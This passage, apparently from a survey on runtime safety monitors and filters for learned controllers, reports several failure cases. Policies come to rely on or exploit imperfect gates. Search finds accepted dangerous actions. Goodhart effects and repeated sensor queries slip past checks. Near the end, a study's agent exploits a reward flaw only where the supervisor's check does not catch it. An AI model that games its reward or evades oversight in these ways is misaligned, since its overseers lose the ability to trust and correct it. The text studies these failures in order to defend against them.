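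### Checking the model during operation

Engineers can compare a model with reality while the system runs, though they can't prove that the two match. An *assumption monitor* checks at runtime whether the conditions a proof relies on still appear to hold. The ModelPlex method derives such monitors from the proof itself.

ModelPlex starts with an offline proof that a model of the machine and its controller satisfies the specification from every permitted starting state. At runtime, the monitor takes two successive measurements and tests whether the model could have led from one to the other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that if it could, the proof also covers the second state. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a Simplex gate checks the controller's decisions, while a ModelPlex monitor also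 checks whether the machine moved as the model allows. For example, if the model predicts that a vehicle braking fully from 10 m/s will slow to 9.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, a reading of 9.6 m/s fails the check.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to imperfect sensors and to actuators that do not follow the controller's commands exactly, for example because a wheel slips. The model then allows any effect within a stated distance of the command, and an alarm means the true effect was outside that range.

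They also prove two results about recovery, the second of which shows a limit on any assumption monitor. If the controller makes a bad decision, the monitor can replace it before it reaches the motors, and the system stays safe. If the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the effect. The system would still be safe if the fallback had taken over when the departure began, but the alarm comes too late for that, and a vehicle cannot return to an earlier state the way software sometimes can.

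A monitor can also watch a learned component that nobody can verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to a neural network that estimates an autonomous system's position or surroundings from sensor data. The researchers first check that the rest of the system would be safe if perception were perfect, then calculate the weakest assumption about the network's estimates under which the system remains safe. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, partly because nobody can model the sensor and every lighting or weather condition, so a monitor checks the estimates as they arrive.

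### How much confidence a monitor can give

Many assumptions cannot be checked with a yes or no. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each one holds. They start from an offline proof about a neural controller and list its assumptions about the starting state, the equations of motion and the sensors. Each assumption gets its own monitor, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers then use recorded data to adjust these outputs, so that when a monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold about 80 per cent of the time.

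If safety requires two assumptions and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying these gives a combined confidence of 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues bound the error in such a product. If each monitor may be off by 0.05 and the product is 0.9, their bound guarantees only that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (0.9 − 0.05)², or 72 per cent.

This bound requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues found this was roughly true in their tests, but warn about assumptions that can fail from a common cause. For example, a freezing night can make the road slippery and cover the camera with frost.

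The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to get up a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the two monitors' confidences differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 0.29 and 0.24 on average, and the product of the two confidences differed by 0.13. For the underwater vehicle, the product's average error was 0.11, about the same as the better monitor's. These averages don't separate underestimates of safety from overestimates, which are the dangerous errors. When the researchers sorted the outputs into ten ranges, the product overstated safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst range for both systems. Squaring the product removed the overestimates for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error to 0.24, because the squared values were too low.

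A combined confidence of this quality can justify slowing down or calling a person, but it is far too coarse to show that a system fails less than once in a million hours.

### Three ways to a violation

Once a system has a gate, a fallback and an assumption monitor, every violation belongs to one of three cases:

- The violation happens although all the assumptions hold.
- An assumption fails, and no alarm comes until it is too late for the fallback to help.
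- An assumption fails and an alarm comes while a good fallback could still help, but the fallback does not keep the system safe.

These cases are mutually exclusive, so the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. A proof that the gate is sound shows that the probability of a violation under valid assumptions is zero, or bounded if the specification allows some risk. The proof does not cover the two cases in which an assumption fails.

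Measuring a monitor's errors can help account for missed or late alarms. Al-Eryani describes work by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor and uses its detection time and rates of missed and false alarms to calculate a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period. Al-Eryani objects that these rates describe random errors, whereas an attacker who can make safe and unsafe states look identical can choose when to cause a missed alarm.

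Better detection alone is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an assumption fails on one trip in 1,000, the monitor misses 10 per cent of these failures, and the fallback cannot handle 20 per cent of those the monitor detects. If every missed or unhandled failure leads to an accident, there are on average 2.8 accidents per 10,000 trips. A perfect monitor would reduce this only to 2. Any further improvement has to come from a better fallback or from assumptions that fail less often.

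The vehicle's brakes are a difficult case because both the alarm and the fallback depend on them. While the vehicle accelerates or holds its speed, its motion is the same whether the brakes could deliver 5 m/s² or 4. A ModelPlex monitor, which compares each step with the model, therefore correctly finds no discrepancy until the fallback starts to brake. After a tenth of a second, the speed is 9.8 m/s instead of 9.7, and the monitor raises the alarm. By then the obstacle is 9.5 m away and the vehicle needs 12.0 m to stop. At 10 m/s, the vehicle had to start braking at least 12.5 m from the obstacle, so the alarm comes about three tenths of a second too late.

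Ordinary braking gives only partial evidence of how hard a vehicle can brake. A driver who stops gently at 2 m/s² every day learns that the brakes can deliver at least 2 m/s², but not whether they can deliver 5 m/s². A cautious gate could base its checks on only the hardest braking it has recently measured. If that were 2 m/s², it would block a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s from accelerating within 27 m of the obstacle.

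Engineers can also have the vehicle test its brakes while it still has plenty of room. Full braking for a tenth of a second would reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s with good brakes and by 0.4 m/s with weak ones, so the speed sensor would have to resolve a difference of 0.1 m/s. If the test shows weak brakes, the gate can recalculate with 4 m/s² and stay safe. But the test measures the brakes and the road only at that moment, so it would miss a wet patch a hundred metres further on, or brakes that fade when they get hot during a long stop.

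### Where the monitors can stop

Each monitor relies on its own assumptions, and adding monitors to check those assumptions could go on forever. The brake test requires an accurate speed sensor. A second monitor could compare that sensor's readings with satellite positioning, but then the satellite receiver has to work. Confidence monitors need recorded data that resemble the conditions in which the system will operate.

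A proof can end the regress for the monitor's program. Mitsch and Platzer argue that a satisfied monitor is evidence of safety only if someone has proved that the monitor checks the right condition. ModelPlex produces this proof together with the monitor, and VeriPhy can turn the result into verified machine code. People still have to trust the proof checker, but they already rely on it for the gate.

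Hardware is harder to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to build systems from simple sensors, actuators and chips, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a way to detect tampering. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a given machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, and agrees that the hardware must also be trustworthy. Establishing that eventually requires inspecting factories and testing parts.

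Designers can reasonably stop adding monitors when another would no longer reduce the total risk. A second speed sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. A third on the same power supply adds little protection and can cause false alarms, each of which hands control to the fallback unnecessarily.

It also helps if the remaining assumptions are weak and easy to test. Assuming that the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s², as they did this morning, is far safer than assuming that they deliver 5 m/s². The same applies to the fallback, because a backup that needs the same strong brakes as the main system cannot help when those brakes fail. In a self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions than the main system's.

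The chain can be short for the vehicle, because once the vehicle has stopped on level ground it no longer depends on its braking strength. An aircraft in flight always depends on its engines and control surfaces, so its engineers have to support some assumptions with testing and maintenance, however many monitors they install.

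## Loss of progress and performance

A gate that refuses every action can satisfy the safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex, but a parked vehicle under its control would never move. Less extreme gates can also make a system much less useful. They may refuse safe actions or cause *deadlock*, in which the system stays safe but never reaches its goal. Control may also switch between the policy and the fallback so often that the system moves slowly and jerkily. Refusing actions cannot enforce liveness, so a proof that the gate is sound does not rule out any of these problems.

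### What caution costs

At 10 m/s, a gate designed for braking at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² requires a gap of 20 m instead of 10 m. If the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², the gate intervenes 10 m earlier than necessary.

To express this as lost time, suppose the vehicle must stop right in front of the obstacle, at a loading bay. It approaches at 10 m/s, and the gate slows it just enough to keep the assumed stopping distance within the remaining gap.

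| Braking the gate assumes | Gap needed at 10 m/s | Top speed with 10 m left | Time for the last 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m/s | 3.0 s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 8.9 m/s | 3.25 s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 7.1 m/s | 4.0 s |

One extra second hardly matters on a single trip, but a shuttle making 1,000 such stops a day would lose about 17 minutes. But if brake fade has reduced the maximum deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the same early braking prevents a crash. The gate cannot distinguish the two cases without better information, such as the result of a brake test.

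A gate can also be too strict because its specification demands more than people need. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A drone flies along a line at a speed of at most 1. It can measure its position only in certain stretches, each π units long and separated by gaps of the same length, and it may go without a measurement for up to π units of time. A filter that always keeps the drone within these stretches would hold it in the first one forever, although its goal is in the third. The paper's proposed filter lets the policy leave a stretch as long as a backup controller can still return the drone to one in time.

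### Deadlock in front of an obstacle

Many gates for continuous motion use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The gate limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. The gate picks the command closest to what the policy proposed that respects this limit. A related design uses a single optimisation both to steer towards the goal and to enforce the barrier.

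*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that the combined design can leave a robot stuck even in a simple setting. The robot moves in a plane and can choose any velocity. Its goal is the point (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The controller uses the function V = 3x² + ½y², which is zero at the goal, and heads in the direction in which V falls fastest.

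When the robot reaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5), V falls fastest straight down, so the command contains only downward motion. The safety constraint forbids this motion, and the robot stops. If the robot is pushed a short distance s to the side, the slope of V pulls it back toward the centre line with strength 6s, while the curve of the obstacle turns part of the downward pull into an outward push of only 3s, so the robot returns to the top. In the simulations, even a robot that started well clear of the obstacle, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

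Sliding round the obstacle would have been safe at every moment. The controller doesn't do it because the optimisation treats safety as a hard constraint and progress as a soft one, which it may relax whenever the two conflict.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied controllers that reach the goal from everywhere without a filter. For motion in a plane around a bounded obstacle, they found that adding the filter creates an odd number of false resting points, so there is always at least one. If there are 2l − 1, then l are *saddle points*, which the robot leaves after almost any disturbance. A single false resting point is therefore mostly harmless, but three include a trap. The circular obstacle above has three: the trap at the top and a saddle point on each side, at about (±1.37, 3.6).

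These points do not move if the designer describes the same safe region with a different barrier function. Filters can also make a system cycle endlessly or drift away without limit, although Mestres and colleagues show how to tune a filter for motion in a plane so that cycles cannot occur. For one non-convex obstacle, they found a trap that exists for every controller that would reach the goal without the filter, so replacing one such controller with a better one does not help.

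The remedies therefore change the optimisation or the guidance. Reis and colleagues rotate V while the robot is close to the obstacle, so that its slope never points straight into the obstacle's surface. They prove that this removes every false resting point on the boundary of a safe region described by a convex barrier function, if the robot can control all directions of its motion. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) changes the optimisation instead. The modified version keeps the safety guarantee and removes all false resting points inside the safe region, but only one type of those on the boundary.

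Several robots can also block one another, which is called deadlock. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines it as a state in which every robot has stopped, every command is zero and no robot has cleared the conflict area. Two identical robots that meet at a narrow doorway can deadlock if each gives way to the other. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) breaks this symmetry by giving the two robots in a pair unequal settings, and adds barriers that require progress towards intermediate waypoints. It presents these as practical measures that make deadlock less likely, not as a proof that it can't happen.

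### Switching back and forth

Suppose the track has a speed limit of 10 m/s and the policy always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Whenever a command would break the limit, the gate instead applies full braking for a tenth of a second. From 10 m/s, the vehicle drops to 9.5, climbs to 9.7 and 9.9, drops to 9.4, and climbs back to 10. It brakes hard twice every 0.7 seconds and averages 9.7 m/s. The loss of speed is small, but passengers would find the ride unbearable and the brakes would wear out quickly.

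A filter that changes the command as little as possible would reduce the acceleration to zero and hold 10 m/s. A gate that has to switch to a separate fallback can leave the fallback in control for longer, which gives a smoother ride but slows the vehicle further. The third option is to change the policy so that it no longer outputs commands the gate blocks.

### A shield that stopped the robot

Deadlock can look like success if engineers count only violations. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own work with simulated robot arms in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their gate was supposed to keep the arm's hand out of a small square zone. Whenever the hand came within 8 cm of the zone, the gate replaced the whole command with zeros. The gate scored almost perfectly in their test program, which recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time,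 but not whether the robot completed its task.

The first of two faults was in the connection between programs. The test program looked up the hand's position under a name that the simulator never used, found nothing, and used the point (0, 0, 0) instead. The gate therefore checked that point at every step, not the hand's real position. Because the point lay inside the forbidden zone, the gate blocked every action. Had it been outside, the zone check would have passed every action, which would have been far more dangerous.

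The second fault was in the settings, which put the forbidden zone in the middle of the space where the arm had to work. The zone extended 5 cm from the origin in each direction, and the margin increased this to 13 cm.

Qin and colleagues then gave the gate the real position of the hand and repeated the test with deliberately unsafe commands, running 50 episodes for each of six tasks. The gate still discarded between 75 and 100 per cent of all actions, and no robot completed any task while it was on. It removed at least 98 per cent of the violations on the five tasks with one arm, but only 35 per cent on the task with two arms, because it monitored only the first arm.

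The last result is weak evidence that the gate had paralysed the arms, because the robots also failed at five of the tasks in every episode without the gate. Four of those five tasks used randomly initialised policies. On the remaining task, the gate reduced success from 2 per cent to zero, a difference of one episode in 50. The share of discarded actions is much better evidence of paralysis.

Qin and colleagues conclude that a test of a safety mechanism must show that the mechanism acted and that the system still works. They also name two simple checks that would have caught the faults. Engineers can confirm that the gate allows a recorded movement known to be good, and that the state the gate receives matches the simulator's reported state.

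### When a gate costs nothing in the long run

A gate does not have to reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy trained behind an ideal gate can learn to perform as well as the best policy that never causes a failure.

They define a *perfect filter* by two properties. Whatever the policy proposes, the action that takes effect leads only to recoverable states. And if the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged. The theorem treats this filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns in a world where every action has a safe effect. It has three parts:

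- No training run ever leaves the set of recoverable states, however bad the policy still is.
- A learning method that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, provided that it still explores enough.
- If the trained policy is within ε of the best achievable reward in the filtered world, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that is always safe in the real one.

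The last part follows from how the value of a state is calculated. This value is the highest reward the system can expect from that state, counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. In the filtered world, it is the maximum over everything the policy might propose, after the filter has acted. In the real world with a safety constraint, it is the maximum over safe actions alone. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so the two maximums cover the same actions. The values are therefore equal in every recoverable state.

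The theorem also requires that every training run starts in a recoverable state, that rewards are bounded, that neither the rewards nor the behaviour of the environment changes over time, and that the same filter stays in place after training. It covers the final result of training but doesn't address how long training takes.

Engineers will rarely meet the condition that the filter be perfect. The gate that assumes braking at 2.5 m/s² on a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² fails this condition because it blocks safe actions. The same proof then shows only that the policy can become the best among those the gate allows, so the vehicle at the loading bay still takes four seconds instead of three.

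The theorem suggests another way out of deadlock. The robot on top of the circular obstacle stops because its controller ignores the obstacle and relies on the safety constraint to prevent a collision. A policy trained with the filter in place would get no reward for standing there, and it could learn to move sideways, which is safe. However, the theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

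Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. Exact methods can compute a perfect filter only for systems with up to about six state variables. The car's sensors produced 40 or 72 numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate a perfect filter. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely. This filter prevented every violation in all five training runs of each task. Another filter, which relied on a network's estimate of whether the state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

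With either filter, the policies ended up earning at least as much reward as those trained without one. In the circling task, the simulating filter also sped up training considerably, probably because the car spent less time driving into the wall. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a policy behind a learned filter, proves a similar equivalence for a perfect filter but warns that this result is not guaranteed to hold for the controller people deploy.

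### Training with and without a gate

The theorem covers only a policy that keeps its gate. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first large experiments on whether a policy can do without it. They trained 880 small networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, then tested each network with and without its gate.

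The spacecraft had to arrive slowly and stay within a speed limit that fell as it approached. Some gates simulated the fallback to decide whether to intervene, and others used a safe region worked out beforehand. In some set-ups, the policy lost a little reward each time the gate intervened. The table gives average success rates for policies trained with a gate in place. Training used PPO, a widely used learning method.

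| Task | Type of gate | Penalty for interventions | Success with gate | Success without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | Simulates the fallback | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | Simulates the fallback | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Simulates the fallback | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Docking in 2D | Safe region | No | 85% | 83% |
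| Docking in 2D | Safe region | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes come to depend on the gate. Whether they did varied even between random seeds in the same set-up. The pendulum policies trained with PPO did as well without the gate as with it, whether or not training had included the penalty. But in another set-up, PPO learned from the gate's corrected commands instead of the policy's own proposals. Those policies kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the gate, but for only about 65 on average without it.

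A policy can also depend on the gate even when its success rate doesn't show it. In the 2D task with a safe region and no penalty, removing the gate barely changed how often the spacecraft docked. But the gate had intervened in 242 of an average 349 steps, and without it the spacecraft broke the safety rules in 155 of 230 steps. The policy had learned to fly too fast and relied on the gate to slow the spacecraft down. With a penalty, the gate intervened about once in 710 steps.

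Policies trained without a gate but with a penalty for breaking the rules performed well most consistently. Where training has to be safe from the start, for example on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a gate with a penalty for interventions.

More recent work found a clearer benefit from training with a gate. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing, but the system runs uncorrected until the next command. The gate predicts the state at the end of the interval. If that state is unsafe, the gate substitutes a simple backup command and the shortest interval, and the policy receives a penalty.

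When the researchers removed the override and the penalty, the average interval became shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84:

| System | Interval with the gate | Interval without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Here the gate improved performance, probably because the policies could try long intervals without failing. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects. Once trained, the best policies hardly ever triggered the gate. The results also depended on the learning method. With PPO, the pendulum's policy either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the gate, and its best average interval was only about 0.09 seconds.

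### Learning to rely on the gate

The theorem on perfect filters shows why a policy might come to rely on its gate. In the filtered world, the policy earns the same reward whether it brakes in time or proposes to accelerate and leaves the braking to the gate, so training does not favour braking in time. The vehicle's policy could always propose full acceleration and still reach the loading bay quickly and safely. If someone switched the gate off when the vehicle was 11.4 m away from the obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s, this policy would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

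The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways to combine a gate with training. Engineers can add the gate only after training, but then the policy may never learn to be safe. They can train the policy with the gate in place, which makes training safer but may make the policy dependent on the gate. Or they can include the gate's corrections in the reward, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

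Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested the last of these. Policies trained only behind a filter performed much worse without it. When the researchers combined the filter with a reward for proposing safe actions, they could remove it after training, and a humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without it. Removing the filter is useful if the robot's computer is too slow to run it, but it gives up the safety guarantee. The case for the robot's safety then rests on tests of the policy, and no filter corrects a rare mistake.

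Rewarding independence can also reduce performance. The penalty changes the policy's objective, so the policy may stay further from the edge of the safe region than it needs to. In the 2D docking task with the simulating gate, the penalty raised success without the gate from 34 to 46 per cent but lowered success with the gate from 92 to 73 per cent. *FAITH* leaves safety out of the task reward for this reason. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter in training and use, and reports that policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because they interfere with the task.

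A policy's dependence on the gate does no harm as long as the gate works and stays in place, but it directly affects safety if the gate can fail. Suppose the vehicle's gate is out of action at one stop in 1,000. A policy that never brakes by itself would then crash once in 1,000 stops, while one that needs the gate at only one stop in 1,000 would crash about once in a million, if the gate and the policy fail independently. Engineers who want to rely on the lower rate need evidence about the policy as well as the gate. They also have to repeat the tests after retraining, because the new version may depend on the gate more.

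### What evidence about the policy can add

Even if the gate never fails, people need to know that the system will do its job. As the false resting points show, a proof of this has to cover the policy and the gate together. Alternatively, engineers can prove that the policy reaches its goal and that the gate would accept every action the policy proposes on the way. The gate then never changes an action, so the proof about the policy also holds for the complete system.

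Where engineers cannot obtain such a proof, tests can provide weaker evidence. The most informative tests record how often the system completes its task, how long it takes and how often the gate intervenes. In simulation, engineers can also switch the gate off to measure how much the policy depends on it. If the complete system finishes 300 independent test trips without getting stuck, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it gets stuck on fewer than 1 per cent of trips, provided that the test trips resemble the real ones.

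A 1 per cent failure rate would be far too high for crashes, but it may be acceptable for a delivery vehicle that sometimes gets stuck and has to wait for help. With a sound gate, a policy that performs worse than its tests suggested causes delays instead of collisions, so the evidence that it makes progress can be much weaker than a safety proof. This holds only where waiting is safe. If an artificial pancreas gets stuck with its pump switched off, the result is a medical emergency, so the evidence that its policy keeps working has to be as strong as the evidence for the gate.

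## What happens when the policy is optimised against the gate

A policy that trains behind a gate earns reward only from actions the gate allows. If the gate wrongly allows a dangerous action that brings a high reward, training makes the policy choose that action more often. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the policy has no information about how the gate works.

If engineers have measured a gate's error rate instead of ruling out errors by proof, that rate may not hold for a policy optimised against the gate. They usually measure it on the actions an ordinary policy proposes, and a policy that searches for high reward among the allowed actions proposes different ones.

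The vehicle's worn brakes deliver 4 m/s², but its gate is still set for 5. A gentle policy that starts braking 25 m from the obstacle, at 2 m/s², never comes near the gate's limit, so engineers could record a million stops without an accident. Another policy, with the same faulty gate, was trained in simulation with good brakes and earns more reward for shorter trips. It holds 10 m/s until the gate intervenes, between 10 and 11 m from the obstacle, and then hits the obstacle at 3.5 m/s or more on every trip.

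### How search multiplies a small error rate

Suppose one candidate action in 1,000 is dangerous but passes the gate. A policy generates N independent candidates and takes the passing candidate with the highest predicted reward. The probability that at least one dangerous candidate passes is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 9.5 per cent for 100 candidates, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99.9 per cent for 10,000.

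Whether the policy then takes the dangerous action depends on how highly that action scores. If danger and reward are unrelated, the choice is effectively random, and the risk stays near 0.1 per cent however many candidates there are. If the dangerous candidates always score best, the risk with 1,000 candidates is the full 63 per cent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives exact formulas for AI systems that generate many answers and submit one. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, the share of submitted answers that are correct levels off at the verifier's average precision. If it picks by score, the share depends on the verifier's precision at the top of the score range. For a gate, the important figure is therefore the error rate among the most rewarding actions it allows. In control problems these are often the riskiest actions, because driving faster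 and closer to obstacles saves time.

Extra attempts can do harm even if we ignore the computation they use. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. When a wrong program that passes was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. The models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining hard ones a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

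The 63 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent across candidates, but they may cluster in certain states. Suppose all the gate's errors occur in 1 per cent of states, where it wrongly accepts 10 per cent of candidates. The average error rate is still one in 1,000, but a search over 1,000 candidates finds a wrongly accepted one in only about 1 per cent of states.

This helps only if the policy does not learn to enter those states. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a person who had spent four and a half hours blocking disastrous moves in video games. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a disaster, this gate cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Some deaths continued because the game-playing agent found situations in which the gate failed.

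### Why a sound gate leaves nothing to find

The best reply is that a sound gate with an over-approximating world model never wrongly accepts an action, so trying more candidates cannot find an error. The safety theorems of Black-Box Simplex and of Oh and colleagues hold for every policy, including one that searches for errors in the gate.

Omohundro, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats the objection as a reason to use proofs. He expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness, and concludes that only a proven safeguard will hold.

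Some learned gates also withstand a hostile policy if the danger is easy to recognise. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a disaster. Their gate blocked every such move, even from an agent they had previously rewarded for making them. This is strong test evidence, though it doesn't prove that the gate has no errors.

If the gate is sound, errors can arise only outside its proof, in the world model, the specification, the state estimate or the gate's coverage of actions. Optimising the policy against the gate can still make those errors much more frequent.

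### Errors in the world model

*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy does well in a model because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if some policy has a higher expected reward than another in one model but a lower expected reward in the other. If policies may change their behaviour over time, any two models that rank policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Allowing only a finite list of policies does not always prevent this.

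This theorem does not refute the reply, because a sound gate checks whether actions are safe instead of ranking policies by reward. It checks each action against every behaviour the model includes, and the true behaviour is one of them. A gate that relies on a single best estimate of the world lacks this protection.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers trained a planner for a simulated robot arm inside a learned model. The model predicted that the arm would pick up a cube even when its gripper had missed. Retraining the model on the failures, and the planner on the corrected model, raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent, and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another learned model. The researchers could not determine when the problem would return.

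Long predictions make exploitation more likely. *WoVR* (2026) found that errors accumulate in long simulated runs until the model shows success where a real robot would fail, so training rewards the wrong behaviour. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation on a task where a two-link arm must swing upright. The paper suggests this is because its method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

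These experiments measured task success and did not include a safety gate, but a gate that used the same learned model would have relied on the same false prediction about the cube. Engineers cannot simply shorten the gate's predictions, because the gate has to establish permanent safety.

### Goodhart's law and the specification

When a harm is hard to define, a specification often uses something easier to measure in its place. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may track harm well in normal situations but fail when a system optimises against it. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

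Suppose a delivery robot's gate requires it to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Ordinary robots that keep this distance may also drive slowly and considerately. A policy rewarded for speed may learn to pass everyone at full speed, exactly one metre away. The gate still enforces the rule correctly, but the rule no longer prevents the harm it was meant to.

A gate has an advantage over a reward because a policy can satisfy it completely and then gain nothing by optimising it further. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of safety specifications. The robot gets no extra reward for appearing safer than the one-metre rule requires, but the reward for speed still pushes it towards the limit, where the difference between the rule and its purpose matters most.

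### Repeated requests and sensor noise

A policy can also search by repeating a request. Suppose the vehicle has stopped close to the obstacle, and the policy keeps proposing to creep forward. The distance sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the gate subtracts a safety margin of 30 cm from each reading.

Every reading that is too long may let the vehicle creep a little closer. Once it is almost touching the obstacle, the gate allows the final movement only if a reading is at least 30 cm too long, which has a probability of about 0.13 per cent for one reading. The policy sends ten requests a second, so it gets 100 readings in ten seconds. If the readings are independent, the probability that at least one is 30 cm too long is about 13 per cent.

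If the sensor could never be wrong by more than 30 cm, a 30 cm margin would prevent contact however often the policy queried the gate. The margin therefore has to cover the largest possible error, not just the usual one. If the error has no such limit, the gate can combine several readings or prevent a single long reading from overriding many shorter ones.

The policy may also influence how much the gate can observe. A gate that relies on a best guess about hidden areas may reward the policy for driving where the sensors see little. A gate that allows for every state compatible with the sensor readings discourages this, because it permits fewer actions when it has less information.

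### Missing checks and harmful combinations

A correct rule does not help if an action is never checked against it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for software agents that plan medical evacuations. One of the gate's rules limited where patient records could go. When the researchers tested their own gate, they found that three of the five tools able to place a record did so without this check. They discovered one of these gaps when an agent happened upon it during a test run.

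Kekatos and colleagues also found that an agent could issue an approval that another rule required from someone else. They corrected both faults and added a test that tries every tool able to place a record. They conclude that complete enforcement depends on the available tools as well as the rules. A proof about a rule does not show that the rule covers every way to produce the restricted effect.

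A series of permitted actions can also cause harm. In the study's main example, a medical flight obtains protected status, its cargo list changes to include ammunition, and it crosses the front line. Each step may be lawful on its own, but together they misuse the protection. In tests with nine designed attacks, a gate that judged each action separately missed two thirds of them and interfered with a third of the legitimate runs. The full gate, which combined checks on location, history and text, stopped all nine and blocked no legitimate run.

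It also caught every attack among 400 randomly varied scenarios, but the researchers had designed the attack types around their own rules, so the result provides little evidence about kinds of attack they did not think of.

A gate that records the relevant earlier actions can treat a harmful combination as a bad prefix and block the action that would complete it. This works only if all the relevant actions pass through the same gate or the gates share their records. Two payment agents with separate gates, each enforcing a daily cap of £1,000 per recipient, could together send one recipient £2,000 in a day.

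### How training changes what the policy proposes

How a policy responds to a gate depends on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared several learning methods in a small artificial world. The agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and in both it could either do the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, doing the task earned 2 points and exploiting the flaw earned 3. In the simulation, doing the task earned 0 and exploiting the flaw earned 1.

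If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor stopped the agent, and the agent lost 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ended up in the place it had not chosen. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

| Learning method | Place chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
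|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

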